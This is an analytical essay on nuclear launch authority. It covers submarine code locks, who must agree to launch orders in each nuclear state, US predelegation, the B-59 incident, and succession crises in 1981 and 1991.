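American missile submarines did not require a code from outside until much later. According to Bellovin's slides, the Navy had added a use control system by 1997. The socialist news site WSWS (2007), reporting on a BBC *Newsnight* programme, gives 1991 as the end of the exemption, but Bellovin's date is more reliable because he worked from technical literature and official releases.

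The argument for exempting submarines was that nobody was likely to capture one at sea, no foreign crew had charge of the missiles, and radio contact was poor. The slowest signals, which reach a boat at depth, carried about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit number contains about 40 bits, so sending one that way would take about 40 minutes. Submarines can receive faster signals closer to the surface, but a lock that needs a code from outside still makes every missile on board depend on receiving a radio message.

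Britain has kept the arrangement that the United States gave up. In law and custom, only the prime minister may order a nuclear strike, but the crew of HMS *Vanguard* keeps the launch key on board (Japan Times, 2025). The UK Defence Journal reports that a submarine's commander, with the support of the crew, can launch its Trident missiles without any code from the chain of command. It says the government disclosed in 2007 that British weapons had no PALs, and that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, with a key in a simple lock like those on bicycles.

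Ministers had been less forthcoming in 1995. Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the American-made Trident missiles would have coded control devices, and whether Britain alone would control them (Hansard, 1995). Lord Henley, for the government, declined to discuss command arrangements in detail and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent".

Anderson reports a British concern that, under the American approach, an attack could kill the people entitled to release the weapons and leave a commander unable to arm them. Britain therefore keeps the arming material in safes on board its submarines, with a letter of instructions from the prime minister. If a code were held in London instead, an enemy could disarm the submarines without finding them, by destroying London. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom* describes communications with multiple paths, frequencies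 and fallbacks, intended to let the prime minister always reach the submarines. But planners who were certain of those links would have less reason to keep the means of launching on board.

Critics reply that a rogue crew could then start a nuclear war. According to WSWS, *Newsnight* called Britain the only nuclear power without a fail-safe and contrasted it with the United States, Russia and France. "Only" is hard to justify when so little is public about several other nuclear states. The underlying criticism is still fair, because although a launch would require several officers to cooperate, no equipment would stop them if enough agreed.

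Splitting a lock's code among the officers would prevent any one of them from acting alone, even with access to every safe, and the lock would still work after London was destroyed. But the officers could act together without an order, because between them they would have the whole code. Preventing that would require keeping part of the code ashore, which would bring back the danger that the British arrangement exists to avoid. Britain has accepted a greater risk of an unordered launch in return for a smaller risk that an ordered one fails, and nobody outside the government can quantify either risk.

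### What an open lock proves

When a lock opens, it shows that someone had the code. In 1973, every launch officer in the force knew the code for a Minuteman panel set to zeros, so unlocking the missiles did not show that anyone had ordered a launch. Since 1977, unlocking them has been good evidence that the code came from outside the bunker. It is weaker evidence that the president gave the order, because the unlock codes come from the command centre, not from his card. If an officer there sent them on his own initiative, the locks would still open.

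Bellovin adds that Air Force bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. Storing copies in several places helps the codes survive an attack on the command centres, but every place that holds them needs guarding, and so does whatever decrypts them. The lock moves the power to fire from the crews to the people who keep the codes, and no lock on the weapon can check whether those people had an order.

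## Who must agree to an order in the other nuclear states

The American president needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear strike. The arrangements in several other nuclear states sound more collective. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compared all nine nuclear states and found no single model.

A second official's role in a launch order can vary widely. The official may be entitled to refuse an order they consider bad, or may only have to confirm that it came from the leader. Other officials have no say in the decision but control something needed to carry it out, such as a code or a warhead. Public descriptions often don't make clear which role an official has. In practice, an official whose only job is to confirm an order can still block it by doing nothing.

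The table covers peacetime arrangements, with the leader alive and in contact.

| State | Who may order | Who else takes part | Reported authentication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff; specialists dispute whether either must agree | Linked briefcases, then General Staff codes | Official on the president's role, specialists' accounts on the rest |
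| Britain | Prime minister | Two officials who authenticate the order; probably nobody with a veto | Pairs of people check codes at each stage | Official on the prime minister's role, historians and former officials on the rest |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff; chief of the defence staff | The president's code and a general's code | Legal texts and testimony |
| China | Central Military Commission, probably meaning Xi Jinping | Perhaps other party leaders | Special codes and step-by-step checks | Official on the commission's role, mostly inference on the rest |
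| India | Prime minister, who chairs the Political Council | Perhaps the national security adviser | Two people release at every level | Official doctrine and a former commander |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Its other members, by consensus or majority | Separate codes, one of them in three parts | Statute and officials' statements; the effect of the 2025 changes is in dispute |
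| Israel | Probably the prime minister | Probably the defence minister | Perhaps several keys | No official text |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Perhaps senior officers | Nothing public | A law, but almost nothing on practice |

### Russia's three briefcases

Russia's 2014 military doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. He has a *Cheget*, a type of briefcase communications terminal that entered service in 1985. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that only three people are thought to have one: President Putin, Defence Minister Andrey Belousov and Chief of the General Staff Valery Gerasimov.

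According to the magazine Russian Life (2025), a warning of attack switches Kazbek, the command network behind the briefcases, from standby to combat mode. The president then uses his terminal to talk to the holders of the other two briefcases. The leaders' part of the process produces a *permission command*, which authorises nuclear use. A briefcase can't fire a missile, because the General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the launch order.

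Specialists disagree about whether the president's briefcase is enough:

- Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, thought that the other two briefcases probably pass the president's order down the chain. Neither the constitution nor the doctrine makes their holders decision-makers.
- Kristensen and colleagues say that Belousov or Gerasimov must cosign the order. They cite Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a specialist on Russian nuclear strategy. Ven Bruusgaard (2022), in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making*, gave a similar rule as the one found in most reporting, with two briefcases needed and the president's always one of them.
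- National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Briefcases* (2018) describes a "triple key" that needs codes from all three men. Russian Life also has both of the others confirming the order.

The first two accounts differ less than they appear to. Korda, who also co-wrote the 2026 article, allowed that the extra briefcases might be needed to transmit the order. If the order can't get through without a second briefcase, the person holding that briefcase can block it, whether or not the law gives him a say.

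The three-key version may come from accounts of Soviet practice that writers have continued to repeat. Lewis and Tertrais cite Bruce Blair's account of the system before 1991, in which the president and the defence minister each sent a code and the chief of the General Staff combined them with his own. They also cite Valery Yarynich, who wrote a standard work on Russian command and control and said in 2003 that the three men "together" prepare the authorisation. He did not mention a briefcase for the chief of the General Staff.

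No public Russian document establishes who must agree to a launch order. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on Russian weapons numbers sometimes cite one another in a circle, and reports of the cosigning rule could have the same problem. The 2026 article is the best current account of the rule, but it isn't independent confirmation because it relies on a specialist who was herself summarising other reports.

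A second signature also does not constrain officers who already hold the codes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an older description of the post-Soviet system, says the General Staff could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". Blair similarly wrote that Soviet political leaders had the right to use the weapons, while the General Staff and the commanders had the ability.

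Formal authority may not match political power either. Dmitry Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012, while Putin was prime minister, a post that does not seem to come with a nuclear briefcase. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Medvedev could have ordered a launch without Putin's approval. He had the formal authority, but outsiders don't know whether the generals would have called Putin first.

Launching Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons would involve more people. BusinessLIVE (2022) reports that a defence ministry directorate stores their warheads and that its head answers to the defence minister. Putin would probably consult senior members of his Security Council, then have the General Staff order troops to join a warhead to its missile or aircraft, and Western intelligence might notice. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether releasing the warhead requires a separate order.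 If it does, the directorate is a further check on an unauthorised launch.

Belarus claims a veto over some Russian nuclear weapons. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Addresses Nuclear Weapons in New Military Doctrine*, President Lukashenka signed a decree under which nuclear-armed Iskander missiles can be used only with his consent. Russia still controls the warheads, so Lukashenka could at most withhold Belarusian launchers and crews. He could not order a nuclear strike, and Russia could fire from its own territory without asking him.

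### Britain and France

According to official British texts, only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. The prime minister could give the order from a bunker under Whitehall, or from anywhere with secure communications and two senior Cabinet Office staff, one military and one civilian, to authenticate it. Two officers at the Northwood headquarters, near London, check the order's letters and numbers. Further pairs authenticate it on its way to the submarine without decoding it, so they don't know its contents.

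The historian Peter Hennessy has suggested that the prime minister can't issue the order unless the chief of the defence staff, Britain's senior military officer, agrees and adds his own codes. Lewis and Tertrais think this is wrong, because anonymous former officials they consulted in 2018 vigorously disputed it. No public document supports either account. If Hennessy is right, the chief of the defence staff has a veto that Britain's official texts don't mention.

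Britain's tradition of cabinet government favours consultation. During the Cold War, senior ministers were reportedly meant to decide together, though only the prime minister was entitled to act for the government. A modern prime minister would probably call ministers together if there were time, but Lewis and Tertrais found nothing that requires it.

French law is more explicit about the senior officer's role. Under the Defence Code, the chief of the defence staff ensures that the forces carry out the president's order. The president doesn't have to consult anyone first. Until at least the 1980s, the president carried a code on a small card, and in the late 1960s the code had six digits. Later testimony mentions only an "object", which may also be a card. The general who heads the president's personal military staff reportedly authenticates the order by entering a second code.

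France also has a *security chain*, separate from the officers who carry out the order. It usually includes a special unit of the Gendarmerie, the military police force, which reports to the defence minister's office. The security chain checks that the order came from a legitimate authority and that the forces do exactly what the president ordered. These checks are a strong safeguard against forged or altered orders, but they do not protect against an unwise order from the president.

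### China's commission and its missing generals

China's defence white papers put its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. When Lewis and Tertrais wrote, Xi was the only civilian among its seven members, so they inferred that the decision would probably be his alone. They also thought he might consult the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, and one scholar they cite says this committee is supposed to approve nuclear use in principle. Their comparison table therefore lists China, in brackets, as a state with collective deliberation. There is too little evidence to choose between these readings.

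Since 2023 Xi has purged several generals from the commission, including a defence minister and a vice chairman. If its members decide together, fewer people can now argue with him, and those who remain have good reason to keep quiet. If Xi already decided alone, the purges change little about who may give an order. They could still affect lower levels of command, where new or acting commanders would have to recognise a genuine order and pass it on. The white papers say that the nuclear missile force acts on the commission's orders, but that doesn't specify how many members must agree.

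Published accounts of authentication describe special codes and a launch procedure that aborts automatically if any step fails verification. Several steps need at least two authorised officers. The missile force also practises "skip echelon", in which a high headquarters gives orders directly to the launch units. Skipping the bases in between saves time and keeps the chain working if an attack destroys one of them, but it also leaves out officers who might have noticed something wrong.

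Gregory Kulacki, an analyst of Chinese nuclear policy, says that China's missiles and warheads are under separate commands, and that the leadership sends each its own order. A disloyal missile unit would therefore have no warheads to launch. Submarines on patrol can't keep the two apart, because their missiles already carry warheads. In 2019, outside specialists disagreed about whether the navy, the missile force or both would control these missiles.

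### India and Pakistan

India's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use. But under the armed forces' 2017 doctrine, the final decision rests "solely with the prime minister". Both can be true if the council meets and the prime minister decides, but they don't establish what happens if the ministers object or can't meet. The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, an Indian news article, also names both the prime minister and the command authority.

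India's national security adviser may have more practical power over a launch than the ministers. Narang, quoted by Lewis and Tertrais, suggests that the prime minister may be unable to release weapons without the adviser, who connects the political leaders to the Strategic Forces Command. If the adviser is the only connection, he or she could block an order without the legal right to do so.

India may also have given up an older check. Civilian agencies once kept the warheads until the government ordered their release, so the military could not use them on its own. According to the 2017 doctrine, the Strategic Forces Command controls all warheads and delivery systems. If that is literally true, India now depends more on codes and on two-person release, which a former head of the command said applies at every level.

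Pakistan comes closest to a committee with votes. A 2010 law gave its National Command Authority nine members, with five politicians, led by the prime minister, and four military chiefs. Officials spoke of unanimity in 2003, but General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the nuclear force's secretariat, later said that a majority would be enough if consensus failed. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the military would in effect decide, because it has a majority on the committee for nuclear use. But by their own count that committee has five civilians, four chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, the secretariat that manages the arsenal, so the military can at best tie. The army's political dominance supports their conclusion better than the number of seats does.

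A former official of the division says that three people share the code that enables a weapon. This could mean mathematical secret sharing, or just that each person holds one part of a number. Another former official has suggested that it takes two people to move a warhead and three to use it.

In November 2025 Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, whose holder had one of the four military seats. It made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command to run the nuclear forces. Accounts of the effect differ sharply:

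- Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that Munir will have full command over the Strategic Plans Division.
- RANE's *Pakistan's New Constitutional Amendment Reforms the Military and Judiciary* (2025), by a risk-analysis firm, says that the new commander comes from the army, after consultation with the chief of defence forces. South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, describes a four-star army general taking over the abolished chairman's nuclear role.
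- EUAA's *Pakistan Army*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, says that the commander reports through the army's chain of command.
- Asia Times calls the change "organizational housekeeping". It stresses that the prime minister appoints the commander and that a civilian remains at the top.

Some Indian coverage goes further. The Week's *There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025), published before the amendment's final passage, described the authority's former responsibilities as passing to Munir. The Wire says that nuclear authority is now fully his and that he heads the National Strategic Command himself, which conflicts with accounts that it has a separate commander.

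These accounts are better evidence of a change in who manages the weapons than of a change in who may authorise their use. But a change in management could still take away much of the authority's practical control over the arsenal, even if it kept its nine votes. If the officers who store, move and fire the weapons all answer to the army chief, a prime minister's order needs his cooperation, and fewer people outside his command could stop an order he gave himself.

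### Israel and North Korea

Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so no official text specifies who may use them. Its Basic Law requires a government decision to start a war, and a 2018 law lets the prime minister and defence minister order major operations by themselves in extreme circumstances. It is unclear whether either law affects nuclear use. Lewis and Tertrais think that arrangements dating from 1967 require the prime minister and at least one other person, probably the defence minister. They can't say whether the second person consents to the order or only authenticates it.

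The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that Israel's prime minister, defence minister and army chief of staff all had to approve the use of nuclear weapons, and that the head of the air force's approval was later required too. He also reported that a launch needed three keys. Nobody has confirmed these claims publicly. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, and in those cases a rule requiring both to approve would need the agreement of only one politician.

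North Korea's 2013 nuclear law required a final order from the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. A 2022 law, known for its provision on automatic retaliation, replaced it. Senior officers might join the discussion, but North Korea is the only nuclear state that doesn't claim to require two people at any point. Kim said in 2018 that the nuclear button was always on his desk. The remark shows how he wants outsiders to see him, but it is not evidence that such a device exists.

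### Whether more people make it safer

Lewis and Tertrais suggest that every nuclear state might benefit from more deliberation, and they see little evidence that adversaries find collective systems less credible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) adds that most scenarios leave time to include several people in the decision. These points suggest that consultation would have few drawbacks, but they don't show how many bad decisions it would prevent. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that proposals for changing who decides have received little systematic analysis.

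The voting rule matters more than the number of people. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a leader wants to launch, and each colleague independently refuses a bad order either half the time or one time in ten. Each also has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a proper order is needed.

| Whose agreement the leader needs | Bad orders stopped if colleagues refuse half the time | Bad orders stopped if they refuse one time in ten | Proper orders lost |
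|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either of two colleagues | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Both colleagues | 75% | 19% | about 10% |
| A majority of nine, leader included | about 36% | about 0.04% | under 0.01% |

The "either of two" rule resembles the cosigning that Kristensen and colleagues describe in Russia. It loses almost no proper orders, but it is a weak check because the leader needs only one willing colleague. Requiring both colleagues to agree stops three times as many bad orders when they are independent-minded, but loses about one proper order in ten. A committee of nine rarely fails for lack of members, but it stops fewer bad orders than two people who each have a veto.

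The column for compliant colleagues is probably more realistic, since leaders tend to appoint their colleagues and can often dismiss them. The figures also assume that colleagues are independent of one another, but a false warning would reach them all in the same briefing, and an attack on the capital could kill most of a committee at once.

War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* makes a different objection, that the best restraints on an irrational president are informal and mostly exist already. It argues that the armed forces would resist a sudden peacetime order to strike, whatever the law said. That may be true in the United States, but it is a poor general rule, because officers would face far more danger if they refused Kim Jong Un.

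The people who rely on a second signature also have to be able to see it. In Blair's account of the Soviet system, the General Staff and the force commanders sent separate codes to the missile, air and naval forces, so no single headquarters could supply everything a launch needed. If one headquarters instead checks the leaders' signatures and then issues its own codes, a crew can't tell whether two people agreed, one did or none.

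## Who may order a launch when the leader is dead, cut off or in dispute

The arrangements for ordering a launch, whether they involve one, two or nine people, all assume that the leader is alive and in contact. A state can prepare for the loss of its leader through delegation, which authorizes certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they can't reach the leader, or through succession, which transfers the leader's powers to someone else.

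Delegation gives several people at once the power to issue a valid order, and each has to judge alone whether the leader is out of reach. Succession should leave only one person with that power at any moment. But news of a death reaches people at different times, so two people may both believe they hold it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack leaves each senior figure an independent 50% chance of survival. If only the president can order retaliation, half of such attacks would leave nobody able to order it. If seven commanders can also order it, the chance that nobody is left falls to 1 in 256. But suppose that in a severe crisis each commander also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack has happened. The chance that at least one of the seven makes this mistake is about 7 in 1,000.

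### Permission in advance

The United States began delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when it had little early warning and slow communications. Knight-Boyle reports that in February 1956 President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon at hand. On 19 April Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. That date appears in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a later set of instructions that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published with many deletions.

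Wider permission took until late 1959, partly because Eisenhower kept questioning the wording. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a meeting in December 1958 at which he asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. Eisenhower cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want to turn into a major war. His advisers told him that the draft also covered non-nuclear attacks that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

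The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, from about December 1959, calls the people with this permission "Authorizing Commanders". They could act only when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide, and their authority lasted only until they could reach either one. Each had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

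McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules for Johnson in September 1964. As the National Security Archive describes his memorandum, they differed by situation:

| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Had to try to reach the president first? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or a submarine about to fire on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea | No |
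| Major attack on American forces abroad | Strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory | Yes, as far as the safety of his command allowed |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory, if he led Strategic Air Command | Yes, as far as the safety of his command allowed |

Eisenhower thought firing at bombers far from any city was much less serious than the other uses. The rule for forces abroad was meant to keep a battle, such as one over Berlin, from becoming an all-out war. But it depended on the Soviet Union recognising and respecting the limit.

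### What silence proves

A commander with this permission had to work out what it meant if he couldn't reach Washington. The Atlantic commander's instructions told him to identify every possible means of communication in advance. He could assume that an attack on the United States had taken place only after establishing that communication was impossible. Burr (2001) warns that the surviving versions of these instructions are incomplete and that later ones may have replaced them. Still, the passage shows that planners were prepared to treat a loss of contact as evidence of an attack.

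How likely it is that a loss of contact means an attack depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose that an attack would cut off a commander 90% of the time, and that ordinary faults cut him off on 1 day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000,000, losing contact raises it to just under 1%. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, losing contact raises it to about 90%. A commander who loses contact should therefore suspect a fault in a quiet week but an attack in a crisis like this one. Trying other routes helps, because if they fail too, an innocent explanation becomes less likely, provided that the routes can't all fail for the same reason.

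On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him that a commander who came under heavy Soviet attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

In January 1963 Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told colleagues he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). McNamara concluded that only the president should decide how to respond, yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

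Launch crews could not have told a delegated order from a presidential one. According to Burr, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the delegation instructions and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. A bomber or missile crew would have received a coded message from its headquarters and checked it in the usual way.

The public knew even less. Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to. The first published references came in the early 1980s. This secrecy weakened one of the main arguments for delegation, since the prospect of retaliation by surviving commanders can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. But the secrecy had a diplomatic purpose. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of the instructions would restrict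 American nuclear weapons on their soil or even expel American forces.

### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), the most detailed study of them, reports that the orders before October 1968 called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible.

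The evidence is a page of notes from a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended that commanders be allowed to make a limited response, against one country instead of both, and that a conventional attack bring a conventional response. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day. The government kept these details secret for more than forty years. The official printed record, the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, includes Rostow's remark but omits what he was calling dangerous.

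The old response required a person to decide that the conditions had arisen and to send the message. Writers often describe it as automatic, which is true of its size, because the orders gave a commander no smaller option.

It is also unclear how long the orders had required an attack on both countries. Knight-Boyle dates this from 1957, but the 1959 instructions to Strategic Air Command allowed retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible", which seems to exclude a country that had not attacked. The two accounts may be compatible, since the first integrated war plan, completed in 1960, treated the Soviet bloc and China as a single target and so gave a commander no plan for striking only one, even if he was free to choose. Officials have blacked out most of the 1964 text that might settle the question.

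The 1968 revision also set out how the commanders' "personal authority" would pass to others if they were unavailable. Eisenhower had resisted letting the power pass further down the ranks without his specific approval. Delegated authority that is meant to survive an attack tends to require backups for the delegates, and each addition increases the number of people whose order may be valid.

The last known delegation ended in about 1992. Until then, by Knight-Boyle's account, the commander of NORAD could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Kehler told her people gradually recognised that predelegation's risks outweighed its benefits. She concludes that the United States has abandoned it entirely. She may well be right, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval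 for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed, and Burr wrote in 2012 that the status of predelegation was not on the public record.

### B-59, October 1962

A commander can also have the power to use a nuclear weapon without formal delegation, because he has the weapon and nobody can reach him. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

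Witnesses agree that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the torpedo, but they disagree about how close, and about where it happened:

- Orlov, in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, places the crisis under water. Orlov led the boat's radio-intercept team. He says that the batteries were almost flat, men were fainting from heat and bad air, and Savitsky could not contact the General Staff. The captain summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to ready it, shouting that the war might already have started. After consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, he decided to surface.
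- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, places the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In an interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012, he said that searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft had convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, and called the captain back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.
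- Arkhipov spoke about the episode at a conference in 1997. He said that the captain could have dived and assumed that war had begun, but that within minutes it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. He mentioned neither a nuclear order nor any part that he had played himself.

All of these accounts have weaknesses. Ketov wasn't aboard, Arkhipov was defending the navy's reputation, and the National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the order controversial. The incident does not appear in the commanders' draft report from December 1962. But according to the National Security Archive, two other officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, although they did not witness the exchange on the tower. Together, the accounts make it likely that Savitsky gave or began to give such an order and that Arkhipov helped to calm him.

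Orlov's and Ketov's accounts do not support the popular story of a formal vote. *Did You Know?* (The National Interest, 2020) says that the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch between them, and that Arkhipov was entitled to a say because he happened to be aboard. Orlov describes a consultation and Ketov describes Arkhipov calming Savitsky, but neither mentions a rule that required three people to agree. If there was no such rule, the safeguard was Arkhipov's influence over Savitsky, and another submarine might have had nobody like him aboard.

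Losing contact was weak evidence for Savitsky that war had begun. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that the boats' communications were unreliable. If a submarine fails to make contact on half of all peacetime days, losing contact can at most double the odds that war has begun. The explosions around the hull were stronger evidence, but the Americans meant them as a signal to surface.

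Savitsky's spoken order was the only one B-59's crew could have acted on. The surviving commanders later disagreed about their instructions. Some recalled that only Moscow could release the torpedo, while others remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans damaged their hulls. The Americans overhead did not know the boat had a nuclear weapon. If it had fired, they would have had no way to learn that the captain had decided alone, and would probably have blamed the Kremlin.

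### Washington, 30 March 1981

Succession can give someone the right to order a launch before they have the means to do it. When Kennedy was killed in Dallas in November 1963, Vice President Johnson gained that right immediately. He had earlier sent back a briefcase of emergency papers the White House offered him. The warrant officer carrying the president's briefcase had been at the rear of the motorcade, and the Pentagon worried about where he was. According to Burr, General Chester Clifton, a military aide, briefed Johnson on the president's briefcase during the flight back to Washington.

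A few months later, Clifton took notes while the Joint Chiefs explained to Johnson what would happen if commanders could not reach him. The power to order a launch would go to the vice president and, if there was none, to McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, so the military planners understood that power to fall to McNamara, although by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency.

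These two lines became confused in public in 1981. John Hinckley shot President Reagan at 2:27 p.m. on 30 March, and Reagan spent much of the afternoon under anaesthetic. Vice President George Bush was on a plane from Texas without a good secure voice link. When a reporter asked who was making decisions, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said he was in control at the White House until Bush returned, and that the Constitution placed the secretary of state directly after the vice president. The Succession Act puts the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate ahead of the secretary of state. Haig later explained he had meant only that he was managing the government's response that afternoon.

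Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, Bush could have become acting president if Reagan, or Bush and a majority of the cabinet, had signed a declaration. Aides prepared the papers, but nobody signed them, so Reagan kept sole authority while unconscious. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger believed he held military command until Bush could exercise it. He and Haig argued about this in the White House Situation Room, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped the discussions. Weinberger had already moved some bomber crews closer to their aircraft.

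The command centre would probably have accepted an order from Bush most readily. Vice presidents had carried their own briefcases since the Carter administration, and officers would have expected Bush to act for Reagan, though he had not formally become acting president. They might also have obeyed Weinberger, whom they knew and took orders from every day. Haig had no place in the military chain, so an order from him would almost certainly have failed. These are inferences from the procedures, since nobody tried to give such an order.

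A foreign government watching television would have reached the opposite conclusion, because Haig was claiming control. He also told reporters that no alert measures were necessary, which did not fit what Weinberger had told the bomber crews. An observer who detected the crews moving might have suspected deception, although the two men had only failed to coordinate.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, officials plotting against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, cut the telephone lines to his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea. The duty officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase also lost their link to Moscow, and by later accounts they took the briefcase back there the next day. The holders of the other two briefcases were tied to the coup. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov belonged to the emergency committee that had seized power. Mikhail Moiseyev, the Chief of the General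 Staff, was not a member but served under Yazov, and Gorbachev soon removed him.

The committee claimed to be following the rules of succession. It announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that Vice President Gennady Yanayev had assumed his duties, as the constitution allowed if a president could not carry them out. The illness was invented, but checking a code can't expose that kind of fraud. If Yanayev had received a working briefcase and the right codes, the system would have accepted his orders as it would have accepted Gorbachev's, and an officer who wanted to refuse would have needed to know whether Gorbachev was really ill.

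For about three days during the August 1991 coup, Gorbachev had the authority to order a launch but could not use it. The General Staff had the codes and the channels, so it could probably have sent an order that missile crews would have accepted. But the commanders of the missile forces, air force and navy reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. This account depends largely on what the officers said after the coup had failed, when they had good reason to say they had opposed it. There is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow considered using nuclear weapons.

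During the coup, Western governments could not see who held the briefcases, so they watched the nuclear forces. Mobile missile launchers reportedly returned to their garrisons, which was reassuring because a state preparing for nuclear war would be more likely to disperse them. But their return did not show whose order the missile commanders would have obeyed.

### Britain's letters of last resort

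A British prime minister reportedly names deputies from the cabinet who could decide whether to launch if the prime minister were dead or unreachable. In case an attack kills the deputies too, every new prime minister writes a letter of instructions by hand to the commander of each of the four Trident submarines, and the crew locks it in a safe on board. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

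According to former officials and historians, the letter can tell the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to use their own judgement, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States. The commander may open it only after deciding that the British state no longer exists. The full procedure is secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting and whether naval signals have been absent for a prolonged period.

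The BBC is a sensible choice because it does not depend on the navy's transmitters, so a fault at a naval station would not silence both. A fault in the submarine's own aerial would cut off both, but the commander could check for that by listening for foreign stations. If those came in clearly and every British one was missing, he would have good evidence of a catastrophe in Britain, though not of who had caused it. He would also have weeks to listen, which neither Savitsky nor an American commander under attack could count on.

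It is harder to say whose order the prime minister's letter contains. In ordinary law, an agent's power to act usually ends when the person who gave it dies. But British forces serve the Crown, which passes at once to the next monarch, and the prime minister wrote the letter while in office. On that view, the letter is a valid conditional order, and the commander only decides whether the condition has been met. No public legal opinion confirms this. If the letter leaves the decision to the commander, it is predelegation in the full sense, and gives a naval officer more discretion than Eisenhower allowed most of his commanders.

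The letter could also conflict with the wishes of someone still alive. A deputy might survive in a bunker and want to hold fire but have no transmitter that could reach the submarine. A boat already on patrol when the government changes would presumably still carry the previous prime minister's letter. In either case the commander would be following the decision of someone who no longer had the right to make it, and would have no way to know.

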